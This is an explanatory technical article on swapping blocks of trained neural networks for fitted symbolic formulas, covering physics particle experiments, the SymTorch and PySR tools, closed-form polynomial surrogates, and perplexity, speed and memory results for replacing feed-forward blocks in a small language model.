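# Replacing parts of a trained neural network with formulas: effects on behaviour, further training and explanation

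## What it means to replace part of a network with a formula

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes out the rules that the trained network follows, and people can seldom read them from the weights. Researchers can replace one part of a trained network with a fixed formula or a short program that does roughly the same job. They can then run the modified network as it is or train the remaining weights further. The practice developed in physics around 2020, and researchers have since tried it on language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

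### A network as a chain of blocks

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and turns it into an output y through a series of steps. A block is any part of that series with defined inputs and outputs. One very common block is the feed-forward layer, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP. It multiplies its input h by a table of weights, applies a simple function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second table:

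f(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A popular choice of σ changes negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear σ between them, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the block could compute only straight-line relationships. In a language model, each of the two tables can hold millions of weights.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks with feed-forward layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers. Each block computes an update f(h) from the list h and adds it, so that h becomes h + f(h). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A feed-forward layer works on one token's list at a time, while an attention head carries information between tokens. For each token, the head computes shares over that token and the earlier ones,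 then adds a blend of their contents in those proportions. Normalisation layers rescale the list between steps, and a last step converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

Training uses a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 has the same average loss as one that always divides its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one.

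The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each showing how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step computes the gradient and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computation runs backwards from the loss towards the input, so it has to pass through a block to adjust the weights before that block properly. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already had its main training.

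### The swap

Pick one block and call it f. Write E for everything the network does before that block and D for everything it does afterwards. The original network computes

y = D(f(E(x))).

A symbolic surrogate s is a fixed formula or short program that someone has fitted to the block's inputs and outputs and that can run in its place. After the swap the network computes

y = D(s(E(x))).

In a transformer, the residual stream also carries E(x) past the block, so D receives E(x) as well as the block's output. The short notation leaves this out because the swap does not change it.

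Researchers fit s on a sample of inputs, so the fit covers only the values of E(x) that the sample produces, and s may differ greatly from f on other values. Any error in s also affects the output only through D, which may remove a large error or magnify a small one. A close fit between s and f is therefore encouraging, but researchers still have to run the whole network to find out how the replacement affects the output.

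### Where the practice came from

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that push and pull on one another. In these networks, one function computes a "message" for every pair of particles, and another predicts each particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages it receives. The training data included accelerations but not forces. Yet when the researchers trained the network to keep its messages compact, the messages closely matched the true forces in most of the simulations, up to a change of axes.

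They then recorded the inputs and outputs of the message function and applied symbolic regression, a search over formulas for one that is short and fits the data well. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the search returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between two particles and r is their distance. Collect the terms and this is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along one fixed direction. The search did not always succeed. It tended to fail on networks whose messages had stayed spread out over many numbers.

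Training a network first makes the search for a formula for the data far smaller. Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for the message function and another billion for the function that follows it. Searching for both at once would mean considering 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, a formula can be fitted to each in turn, which leaves only two billion candidates to consider.

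As a last step, Cranmer and colleagues replaced all the learned functions in the model with the formulas and refitted the constants to the data, because small errors from the separate fits add up. The final model had no neural parts, whereas work on language models replaces a few blocks and leaves a large network around them.

Such experiments used to take a lot of custom programming. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) released a free software package that wraps a block of a network written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and searches for formulas that fit it. One command replaces the block with a chosen formula, and another restores the original. On the project page, Tan and colleagues attribute the method's limited uptake to engineering chores such as moving data between processors and saving the altered model, which the package handles. Tools like this have made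 the swap routine, and the hard part is interpreting the result.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

Replacing part of a network with a formula and then training the network further leaves a researcher with three models. In the table, the prime marks on D′ and E′ indicate weights that changed during retraining.

| Model | What it computes | What a test of it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | D(f(E(x))) | What the trained network does, which any explanation has to account for |
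| Untuned hybrid | D(s(E(x))) | How well s stands in for f when nothing else has changed |
| Retrained hybrid | D′(s(E′(x))) | How well a network can do the task with s built into it |

A good score for the retrained hybrid is weak evidence that s resembled f, because retraining may have changed the surrounding weights to compensate for the formula's errors or even to perform the block's entire computation. The untuned hybrid gives better evidence about the original network, even when it scores worse.

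"Retraining" can also mean two things. Cranmer and colleagues adjusted the constants inside their formulas. SymTorch keeps the formula fixed and trains the other weights, as in the last row of the table.

Tan and colleagues compared all three models on the Lorenz system, a small set of equations that produces chaotic motion along a two-lobed path. They simulated a single path, used a random linear map to spread its coordinates over more channels, and trained a network to predict how fast each channel was changing. The network's linear encoder, MLP and linear decoder correspond to E, f and D. They then replaced the MLP with formulas and, in a further version, fine-tuned the model with the formulas in place.

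All three versions reproduced the two-lobed shape. The original network predicted best on the path used for training, but both hybrids had much lower average error than the original over 200 new paths with random starting points. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the MLP had fitted the peculiarities of its one training path. The difference in error also shows that the formulas were imperfect copies, because hybrids that agreed with the original everywhere would have had the same errors.

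### A formula beside the network and a formula inside it

People also fit formulas to networks without putting them in. Tan and colleagues gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, four tasks: adding three-digit numbers, multiplying them, counting the ones in a string of digits, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. They fitted formulas to the model's answers. For the product of x₀ and x₁, the search settled on

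x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)),

which is the correct product plus a strange correction. The correct formula was among the candidates for every task except counting, but the selection rule, which weighs accuracy against length, preferred versions with extra terms. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mostly gets these tasks right, with some systematic errors. That seems a fair inference about the answers. It is no reason to think that the model computes a sine anywhere.

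The multiplication formula describes the model but is not part of it. If the formula is wrong for some pair of numbers, the model's answer to that pair stays the same, and the mistake can easily go unnoticed. A surrogate is part of the network, and D receives its output in place of the block's. If s is wrong on an input that matters, the hybrid's behaviour changes, and researchers can measure by how much.

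Some formulas can describe a model's behaviour but cannot replace part of the model. For example, SymTorch includes a method called SLIME, which fits a formula to a model's behaviour near one chosen input. Such a formula can be informative about that case, but a replacement for a block has to work for every input the block receives, which is much harder for a short formula to achieve. A formula that achieves this can do the block's job, but it may not explain how the block did it.

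### Why anyone would do it

The oldest motive for replacing part of a network with a formula is to explain what that part does. Researchers still lack a complete account of how large models work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main goal was long "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks, has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Finding a formula for one block is a far smaller goal. Tan and colleagues take their standard for such a formula from physics, where F = ma is useful partly because it leaves out drag and relativity. Extra terms would make the equation slightly more accurate but much harder to understand. By this standard, some mismatch between s and f is acceptable, though the comparison with physics does not determine how much.

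Researchers also hope that a formula will predict more accurately than a network on data unlike the training data. Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated clumps of dark matter, predicting how much the density around each clump exceeds the average. They held out the fifth of the clumps with the greatest excess, trained a graph network on the rest, and extracted a formula from it. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the held-out clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.089.

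The gap is striking, but it comes from one dataset in a science where short formulas have long worked well. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the data, so its score is only partly due to the network. This motive also conflicts with the aim of explaining the network, because where the formula does much better than the network, it cannot accurately describe what the network does.

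Engineers may replace a block simply to save time and memory. A feed-forward layer multiplies by large tables of weights for every token, while a short formula needs only a handful of operations. The saving depends on removing the block from the computation. A common programming shortcut only overwrites the block's output, so the block still runs and the user gains neither speed nor memory. SymTorch removes the block. When Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven of the 28 feed-forward layers in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model processed 2 to 19% more tokens per second and needed up to 18.7% less graphics memory, but its perplexity rose. Someone who wants only these savings doesn't need to understand the formulas and can judge them by speed, memory and lost accuracy.

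Finally, a surrogate can be code that a person can check. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict, from the text alone, which tokens an attention head will attend to. They replaced a quarter of the heads in three language models with such programs, and average perplexity rose by as little as 16%. A programmer can read one of these programs, run it on tricky sentences and know exactly what it will do on each, which nobody can do from a table of weights. But the other three-quarters of the heads and all the feed-forward layers are as opaque as before, and they still determine what effect the program's output has.

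## Choosing the block and fitting the formula

To replace a block with a formula, a researcher first needs data on what the block does. The block is already part of a working network, so the researcher can easily get this data by running the network and recording every list of numbers that enters the block and every list that leaves it. The remaining step is curve fitting, except that the researcher has to find the form of the formula as well as its constants.

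With SymTorch, the procedure goes like this:

1. Wrap the block. The researcher places it inside an object called `SymbolicModel`, and the network goes on computing what it computed before.
2. Record. The `distill` command runs the whole network on sample inputs with the weights frozen. A hook, which is a small function that PyTorch runs whenever the block runs, copies the block's inputs and outputs.
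3. Reduce the number of variables where possible. A researcher can combine inputs by hand or compress them automatically, as Tan and colleagues do for language-model layers with principal component analysis.
4. Search for formulas, one output at a time.
5. Choose one formula for each output from a list that runs from short and rough to long and accurate.
6. Switch. The `switch_to_symbolic` command turns the chosen formulas into PyTorch code and runs them in place of the block. If any output lacks a formula, the command stops with an error message.

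If a network uses the same block several times in one pass, the code records only the first use, so the formula may fit only part of what the block computes.

### How the search works

SymTorch searches for formulas using PySR, a symbolic regression program that treats each formula as a tree. The tree for m₂Δx + 0.08 has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, m₂, Δx and 0.08. A formula's complexity is its number of nodes, though users can make some operators count for more. By default, SymTorch counts a sine or an exponential as three.

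PySR evolves several separate populations of formulas. Within each population, it repeatedly draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and compares them on a fitness measure that combines accuracy with brevity. It selects the fittest with a fixed probability. If that formula is not selected, the next fittest gets the same chance, so PySR sometimes selects a weak formula.

PySR then copies the winning formula and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another formula. The probability that it keeps the altered copy depends on the copy's fitness. After a set number of these tournaments, it may simplify formulas, for example by turning x + x + x into 3x, and tune their constants numerically. It occasionally moves some formulas to another population.

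Throughout the run, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. These formulas make up the Pareto front, meaning that for each one, every more accurate formula the search has tried is also more complex.

The search gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a formula has six places for a variable. With seven inputs there are 7⁶ = 117,649 ways to fill them, and with seventy inputs there are a million times as many. PySR doesn't try them all, but the right combination becomes much rarer among those it tries. Each output gets its own search, so twenty outputs take only about twenty times as long as one. Tan and colleagues therefore advise cutting inputs more aggressively than outputs.

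Separate searches can't reuse a factor that the formulas share. Both components of a spring force contain the factor (1 − 1/r), for example, so PySR has to find it twice.

### Picking one formula from the front

PySR ranks the formulas on the front by how much accuracy each one gains for its extra length:

score_j = −log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

Here j − 1 is the next simpler formula on the front. Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiment by Cranmer and colleagues and published a full front for a network trained on particles that repel one another with a force proportional to 1/r². The table gives the last five formulas, without their overall scale factors and an added constant of 0.08. Δx, Δy and r mean the same as in the earlier spring formula, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message.

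| Complexity | Shape of the formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula at complexity 18 has two more nodes than the previous one and lowers the loss from 0.0260 to 0.0128, so its score is −log(0.0128/0.0260)/2, or about 0.35, which is the highest. It is also the correct law, because Δx/r³ is 1/r² multiplied by the direction Δx/r. The next formula adds 0.06 to the mass and barely reduces the loss.

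The margin over the formula at complexity 16 is tiny, and that formula gives the force the wrong direction. PySR's default setting guards against such cases by considering only formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here that limit is about 0.019, which excludes the formula at complexity 16.

Because of the logarithm, the score measures proportional improvement. Halving the loss by adding two nodes gives a score of about 0.35, whether the loss falls from 8 to 4 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004. When a formula is already nearly exact, a correction can therefore score well by halving the remaining loss, even if the improvement has no practical value. This probably helps to explain why correct formulas scored lower than versions with strange extra terms in the arithmetic tests described earlier.

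The score also doesn't account for D, the part of the network after the block. A researcher who cares about the hybrid's behaviour can pick a different complexity for each output, run the network with each choice and compare the results.

### What makes a block easy to fit

The search for that 1/r² law succeeded partly because of how the network was built. A short argument explains why the messages match the true forces up to a change of axes. The node function N makes its prediction from a particle's own features v and the sum of its messages, each written e. If we ignore mass for now, N has to output the total force.

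With one neighbour, N(v, e₁) = f₁. With two neighbours the forces add up, so

N(v, e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = N(v, e₁) + N(v, e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so it multiplies the message by a matrix A. If the message e has as many components as the force f and A is invertible, then e = A⁻¹f. The message is then the force measured along different axes, perhaps stretched, so it has a short formula if the force does.

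The argument assumes perfect predictions and considers only a single neighbour. Tan and colleagues trained on groups of four particles, so each particle always received three messages. A network can then add the same constant to every message and subtract three times that constant later, which may explain the stray 0.08.

A bigger problem arises when the message has more components than the force. A message of 100 numbers can contain parts that A cancels out, and can spread the force over all 100. Tan and colleagues compared five training methods on four force laws. They ran the search on two message components per trained network, so each method had eight chances to recover a law.

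| Variant | What happens to the message | Error, spring | Error, 1/r² | Right form, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 components, no restriction | 0.24 | 24.07 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | Only 2 components from the start | 0.16 | 25.25 | 8 |
| L1 | 100 components, with a penalty on their absolute size | 0.20 | 21.67 | 6 |
| KL | 100 noisy components, with a penalty that pulls each towards a standard bell curve | 7.29 | 57.80 | 4 |
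| Pruning | Training gradually removes the components that vary least | 0.23 | 23.77 | 8 |

The errors are average errors in predicted acceleration. Accurate prediction does not make a block easy to fit. The search recovered only half as many laws from the standard network as from the bottleneck network, although the two predicted about equally well. The KL network had more than twice the standard network's error on the 1/r² force, but the search still found the right form in both of its messages.

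Some of these results count as successes only by a generous standard. In the standard network trained on springs, the formulas for two message components had the right form, but both contained only Δy. Some of the other 98 components must have carried the sideways part of the force. The two formulas reveal the law, but they could not replace the message function, because the node function needs both parts of the force.

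Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to get the benefit of a bottleneck without knowing the right number of components in advance. In these runs, though, the pruning schedule reduced the message to two components, the same as the number of dimensions in the system. The experiment therefore shows that gradual removal works about as well as a bottleneck, but not that pruning can be stopped at the right number without knowing it beforehand.

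All these restrictions apply during training. Anyone starting from a finished language model has to take its blocks as they are, and a single task may be spread over several of them. Tan and colleagues call this a main obstacle. They explain that, without suitable constraints, different parts of a network can each learn a fragment of one relationship, and no fragment has a meaningful formula of its own.

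Even a compact block may use coordinates that make its formulas long. In the Lorenz experiment, the network compressed ten channels into three, but its axes differed from those of the true Lorenz equations, which are three short lines. The fitted formulas described similar motion but were much longer, with terms such as 0.04x₁(x₁ + x₂) multiplied by another bracket.

### Which block holds the mass

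The formula in the table above contains m₂ but not m₁, the mass of the particle that receives the message, although the simulated force under this law depends on both masses. Tan and colleagues found the same omission for the 1/r force and trace it to an ambiguity in the network itself.

The network has to predict acceleration, which is force divided by m₁. Each message can be a force, with the node function dividing the total by m₁, or an acceleration, in which m₁ has already cancelled, with the node function passing the total on. Both arrangements give the same predictions for every input, so they fit the training data equally well. The derivation above allows both, since the table A can depend on the receiving particle's features, including its mass.

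If a physicist "corrected" the formula to the textbook force by adding the missing m₁ before putting it into the network, every predicted acceleration would be wrong by a factor of m₁, because the node function does not divide by m₁. A surrogate has to match how one particular trained network divides the calculation between its parts, and another training run might divide it differently. The absence of m₁ from the formula does not show that the network missed its role.

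### Polynomials calculated from the weights

Evolutionary search is one of several ways to get a surrogate. If a researcher has already chosen the form of the formula, gradient descent can fit the constants. Researchers have also had language models write short programs as surrogates for attention heads. For a feed-forward layer, they can calculate a surrogate directly from the weights.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the linear or quadratic function that approximates a layer with the smallest average squared error. It assumes that the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, with a known mean and covariance. The covariance records how the inputs vary together.

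The linear case is short enough to follow. Recall that the layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and write y for W₁h + b₁. If h is Gaussian then so is y, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(σ(yᵢ), hⱼ) = Cov(yᵢ, hⱼ) · E[σ′(yᵢ)],

where E is the average and σ′ is the slope of σ. Suppose σ changes negative numbers to zero. Its slope is then 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the average slope is simply the share of inputs for which yᵢ is positive. Put this into the standard least-squares solution and the best linear surrogate comes out as

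s(h) = W₂PW₁h + c,

where P multiplies each yᵢ's contribution by that share and c is a constant. A unit that is active on 30% of inputs counts at 30% of its strength.

For the quadratic case, Belrose and Rigg treat every product of two inputs as an extra input and do the same kind of fit. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and 307,720 such products, so each output needs more than 300,000 coefficients. That is too many to read one by one, so the result is a formula only in a loose sense. To interpret the coefficients for one output, Belrose and Rigg arrange them in a square table and extract the pixel patterns that contribute most. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top pattern for the class "3" came to look like a 3.

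The quadratic accounted for over 95% of the variance in the outputs of that network, which had a single hidden layer. Belrose and Rigg measured this on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates the digit images. The exact quadratic solution for the mixture took too much computation, so they started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and adjusted it by gradient descent.

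They also tested whether the original network relied on the same pixel patterns as the linear surrogate, by erasing from the test images the ones that mattered most to the surrogate. Erasing four patterns reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and erasing all ten left it close to guessing, although people could still recognise the digits. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it shows that the patterns affect the original network's answers. However, the test did not involve a hybrid, and the surrogate approximated the entire classifier, so there were no later layers to magnify its errors.

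Degree two is the practical limit for the large layers of a language model, because a polynomial of degree n needs on the order of dkⁿ numbers for a layer with k inputs and d hidden units. Belrose and Rigg concede that if the best quadratic is poor, the method alone can do little more.

Belrose and Rigg defend the Gaussian assumption because it keeps the surrogate from fitting the quirks of one dataset. This suits someone studying the weights, but it is a weakness when the surrogate replaces part of the network, because the surrogate will then receive only the inputs that the rest of the network produces. Where the assumption is too strict, they suggest starting from the calculated polynomial and fine-tuning it on real samples. This is probably worth doing for anyone who plans to run the hybrid.

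### Networks that are formulas

Another approach turns the search for a formula into ordinary training. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, build a small network out of units whose own shape is adjustable. Each unit takes a weighted combination z of its inputs and applies a function with trainable parameters. One kind of unit computes

P(z) / (1 + Q(z)²),

where P and Q are polynomials. The denominator is never less than 1, so the unit can never divide by zero. Another kind changes smoothly between an exponential, a sine wave, a damped oscillation, a power law and a logarithm as its parameters change. Other parts of the network multiply two quantities together. PySR has to jump from one operator to another, whereas MorphingNet can slide between them.

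Penalties during training push unneeded units to exactly zero. The program then prunes the network at many different levels, refits each version and picks the shortest one that is accurate enough. The result is a formula, usually a long one. A final stage tries to replace parts of it with familiar functions, and accepts a change only if the error stays within a fixed bound. In one case, this stage reduced a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants to 0.796e^{z₂} sin z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are combinations of a few inputs. The data had 50 inputs, and none of the 45 irrelevant ones remained in the formula.

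Gao and colleagues tested MorphingNet on 130 problems with known answers from SRBench, a standard set of tests for symbolic regression. At the three lower noise levels, it fitted 96 to 97% of them almost perfectly, compared with at most 88% for earlier methods. At the highest noise level, its lead shrank to about two percentage points. On separate synthetic data, the final stage recovered the exact formula in 96 of 104 cases where the right functions were in its library.

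On a million data points, MorphingNet took about five minutes on graphics processors, while Operon, one of the fastest evolutionary programs, typically took 11.8 hours. Fitting a surrogate rarely takes that much data, so this advantage matters less here. With 1,000 points on ordinary processors, MorphingNet and Operon took about the same time, and PySR was at least ten times slower than either.

The ability to find a few useful combinations among many inputs could help more, since PySR fails when there are many inputs. But these test problems all had an underlying formula, whereas a block from a trained network may have no short formula for the final stage to recover.

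### Operators, samples and range

A search can only build formulas from the operators it is given. SymTorch's defaults are addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential. For the particle experiment, Tan and colleagues added subtraction and logarithms and left out sine. For the Lorenz system, they allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are the operations in the true equations.

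When the search lacks the right function, it returns an approximation. Gao and colleagues describe an equation for friction in pipes whose exact solution needs a rare function, Lambert W. A search without that function produced approximations built from logarithms. Similarly, many feed-forward layers contain sharp corners because σ changes negative numbers to zero, and no combination of SymTorch's default operators reproduces such a corner exactly. Adding operators helps only up to a point, since each one enlarges the search.

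The choice of variables can matter even more. In the particle experiment, Tan and colleagues gave PySR Δx, Δy and r instead of the raw positions, along with the masses and charges. Their operators did not include a square root, so it would have been hard for PySR to construct r by itself. They also left out the velocities, which the message function receives. This was reasonable because they knew the forces did not depend on velocity. When nobody knows what a block does, leaving out an input could hide part of its behaviour.

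A modest sample is enough to fit a formula with a handful of constants, and extra points slow the search because PySR tests each candidate formula on the data. Tan and colleagues used 5,000 examples for the particle experiment, and PySR's documentation suggests drawing about 1,000 at random from a large dataset.

If data is scarce, the trained network can generate more. Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten measurements of a physical system and the differential equation it obeys. They then fitted formulas to the networks' predictions and recovered the exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator.

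For a block in the middle of a network, it matters more where the samples come from than how many there are. Gao and colleagues point out that infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of points. If f fits the points x₁ to xₙ, then so does

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any value of c. Collecting more points from the same range does not remove the problem. A term such as 0.001x²⁰ is never larger than 0.001 between −1 and 1, where it would be easy to overlook, but at x = 2 it is more than 1,000.

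Formulas with division can fail even within the range. The multiplication formula in the previous section contains 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀), which is undefined when sin x₀ is about 0.053. Near such a point, the formula can pass an enormous number to the rest of the network.

The recordings used to fit the formula should come from the kind of input that the hybrid will face. A surrogate fitted to a language model's activity on encyclopaedia articles may behave quite differently on computer code. Researchers can easily save the lowest and highest recorded values of each input along with the formula, then check later whether the block's inputs have moved outside that range.

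## Replacing feed-forward blocks in a language model

Tan and colleagues also replaced feed-forward blocks with formulas in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. In the particle experiments, the formula search had few inputs and a known law to find, but these blocks have many inputs and no known law. The researchers changed no weights after a swap and left fine-tuning the hybrids for future work.

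### From 1,536 numbers to eight formulas

Qwen's feed-forward blocks are slightly more elaborate than the two-table version described earlier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the design that most current language models use:

f(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that hardly changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones close to zero. In this model h has 1,536 entries and the intermediate lists have 8,960, so each block contains 3 × 1,536 × 8,960 weights, or about 41 million.

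PySR has no hope of searching over 1,536 variables. Tan and colleagues therefore compressed the block's recorded inputs and outputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. They kept 32 directions for the input and 8 for the output. The surrogate then works like this:

1. Subtract the average input from h and measure what remains along the 32 input directions.
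2. Put the resulting 32 numbers into eight formulas.
3. Multiply each formula's result by one of the eight output directions, add these up, and add the block's average output.

The 40 directions alone take up 40 × 1,536 = 61,440 numbers. That is nearly 700 times fewer than the block's weights, but most of the surrogate is still two tables of numbers with short formulas between them.

Tan and colleagues ran PCA on about 178,000 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran PySR on 6,000 randomly chosen samples for 5,000 iterations, using SymTorch's default operators. They report that in an earlier version of the experiment, the search took seven to eight hours for three blocks on an Apple M4 Max chip. At that rate, all 28 blocks would take about 70 hours.

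Tan and colleagues fitted a surrogate to every block, then swapped the surrogates in one at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. Next they replaced the blocks cumulatively, starting with those that had raised perplexity least. Counting layers from 0, the order was 15, 17, 10, 13, 14, 16, 12, 9, 11, 18, all from the middle of the network. They call this a greedy approach, but they ranked the blocks only once. Measuring again after each swap could reveal blocks that raise perplexity only slightly when replaced separately but much more when replaced together.

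They compared four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the original model.
- **Skip:** an identity function takes the block's place.
- **Compression only:** the real block still runs, but its input is first reduced to 32 directions and its output to 8.
- **Surrogate:** the formulas run between the same two compressions, and the block is gone.

The original model's perplexity on the test text was 10.79. The table shows how much each intervention raised it, along with the surrogates' speed and memory gains.

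| Blocks replaced | Skip | Compression only | Surrogate | Extra tokens per second | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.565 | +0.451 | +0.444 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | +3.815 | +2.955 | +2.547 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | +9.262 | +10.059 | +6.375 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | +40.816 | +58.727 | +19.723 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

### Speed, memory and the competition

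Replacing ten blocks with formulas gives 28.8% more tokens per second, almost as much as the 30.5% gained by skipping those blocks entirely. The memory saved, 158 MB per block, matches 41 million weights stored at four bytes each. Many people run such models at two bytes per weight, which would halve the megabytes saved but leave the percentage about the same.

Tan and colleagues timed the model as it processed existing text without reusing stored results from earlier tokens. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time and does reuse those results, so the speed gain could be quite different.

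They also compared the hybrids with other small models and report that those with one to seven replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity. Their figures support this only for one to four replaced blocks. With five blocks replaced, the hybrid processes 5,302 tokens per second at a perplexity of 14.21, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes 6,048 at the same perplexity. The hybrids with six and seven replaced blocks are slower than Llama and have higher perplexity. The comparison is rough because different models split text into tokens differently, which affects both measures.

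### How much damage the formulas undo

The recovered share is the part of the damage from removing a block that the surrogate undoes. Taking the skip condition as the removal, the share for one block is

(0.565 − 0.444) / 0.565 = 21%.

The same calculation gives 33% for four blocks and 52% for ten, but most of that rise comes from the perplexity scale, not from the formulas becoming more useful. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it stretches differences between bad models far more than differences between good ones. The loss itself, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), does not have this problem. A perplexity of 10.79 is a loss of 2.38 nats.

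| Blocks replaced | Recovered share, in perplexity | Recovered share, in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 30% |
| 7 | 31% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 34% |

The formulas reverse between a fifth and a third of the increase in loss caused by skipping blocks, with no steady trend. Skipping a single block has only a small effect. Without block 15, perplexity rises by about 5%, and the formulas reverse 0.121 points of that rise.

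The results depend heavily on which blocks are replaced. In the version published in February 2026, Tan and colleagues replaced the blocks in layers 7, 14 and 21 without first ranking the blocks. The hybrid ran 8.3% faster than the original, and its perplexity on the validation text rose from 10.62 to 13.76. They ran the skip control on the training text, where skipping the blocks raised perplexity by 8.12 points and using the surrogates raised it by 3.63, a recovered share of 55%, or 48% in loss. In the later version, they chose the three blocks with the smallest effect on perplexity. Skipping these raised perplexity by 2.249 points and using the surrogates raised it by 1.651, a recovered share of 27%.

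Choosing the blocks whose replacement does the least damage keeps the total damage low, but it also selects the blocks where a formula has the least to contribute. Middle blocks generally seem easy to simplify. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced four or five middle feed-forward blocks with linear maps without raising perplexity, with brief fine-tuning after each replacement.

### What the skip condition does

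All these shares depend on what "skip" means. Sun and colleagues write the residual stream after a feed-forward block as

H + F(RMSNorm(H)),

where H is the stream before the block and RMSNorm is the normalisation step, which rescales H to a standard length. Removing the block means setting F to zero, which leaves H as it was. Putting an identity function in the block's place gives H + RMSNorm(H), so the model adds a rescaled copy of the stream to itself.

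Tan and colleagues describe the control as an identity function, "effectively removing the layer", but these are different operations. The notes to their February code, astroautomata's *LLM PCA + Symbolic Regression Experiments*, give the control as "MLP output = MLP input". If the later experiment used the same control, its skip condition added the MLP's input to the residual stream, whereas removing the MLP would have added nothing.

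It is hard to guess how much harm this does. RMSNorm in these models changes the length of the list and also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, so the extra copy points in a different direction from H. If it pointed in the same direction, the next normalisation would cancel much of its effect. The skip condition may be harsher than a true removal, which would make the recovered shares too high, or it may be milder.

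A more serious gap is that the experiment never replaced a block with its average output. Any block's output can be split into a constant part, the average m, and a part that varies with the input. The rest of the network has adjusted to receiving m every time. The surrogate adds m in its last step, whatever the eight formulas produce, whereas the skip condition leaves it out. Unless m is useless, some of the surrogate's advantage over skipping must therefore come from this constant, and all of it may. Tan and colleagues conclude from the comparison with skipping that the surrogate "genuinely captures MLP behavior", but the data can't support that without a run in which all eight formulas return zero.

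*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) replaced feed-forward blocks with the best linear map from inputs to outputs. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which is similar in size to the Qwen model, these maps explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in the outputs of the two blocks tested. For the typical output channel, the map predicted the output less accurately than the channel's own average did. Yet the swaps raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8. These results show that a replacement can track its block very badly and still leave a working language model, so a modest rise in perplexity is weak evidence that the formulas follow the block's input.

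### Damage compounds

Replacing several blocks together increases the loss by more than the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone. This comparison has to be made in nats, because losses add up while perplexities multiply. The increases from replacing each of the ten blocks alone sum to about 0.45 nats. If the effects were additive, replacing all ten would raise perplexity from 10.79 to about 17. It actually rose to 30.52, an increase in loss of 1.04 nats.

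The perplexity increases from replacing blocks separately come from the validation set, and the increase from replacing them together comes from the test set. Using different sets is unlikely to explain the gap, because replacing block 15 raises perplexity by almost the same amount on both (0.441 and 0.444 points).

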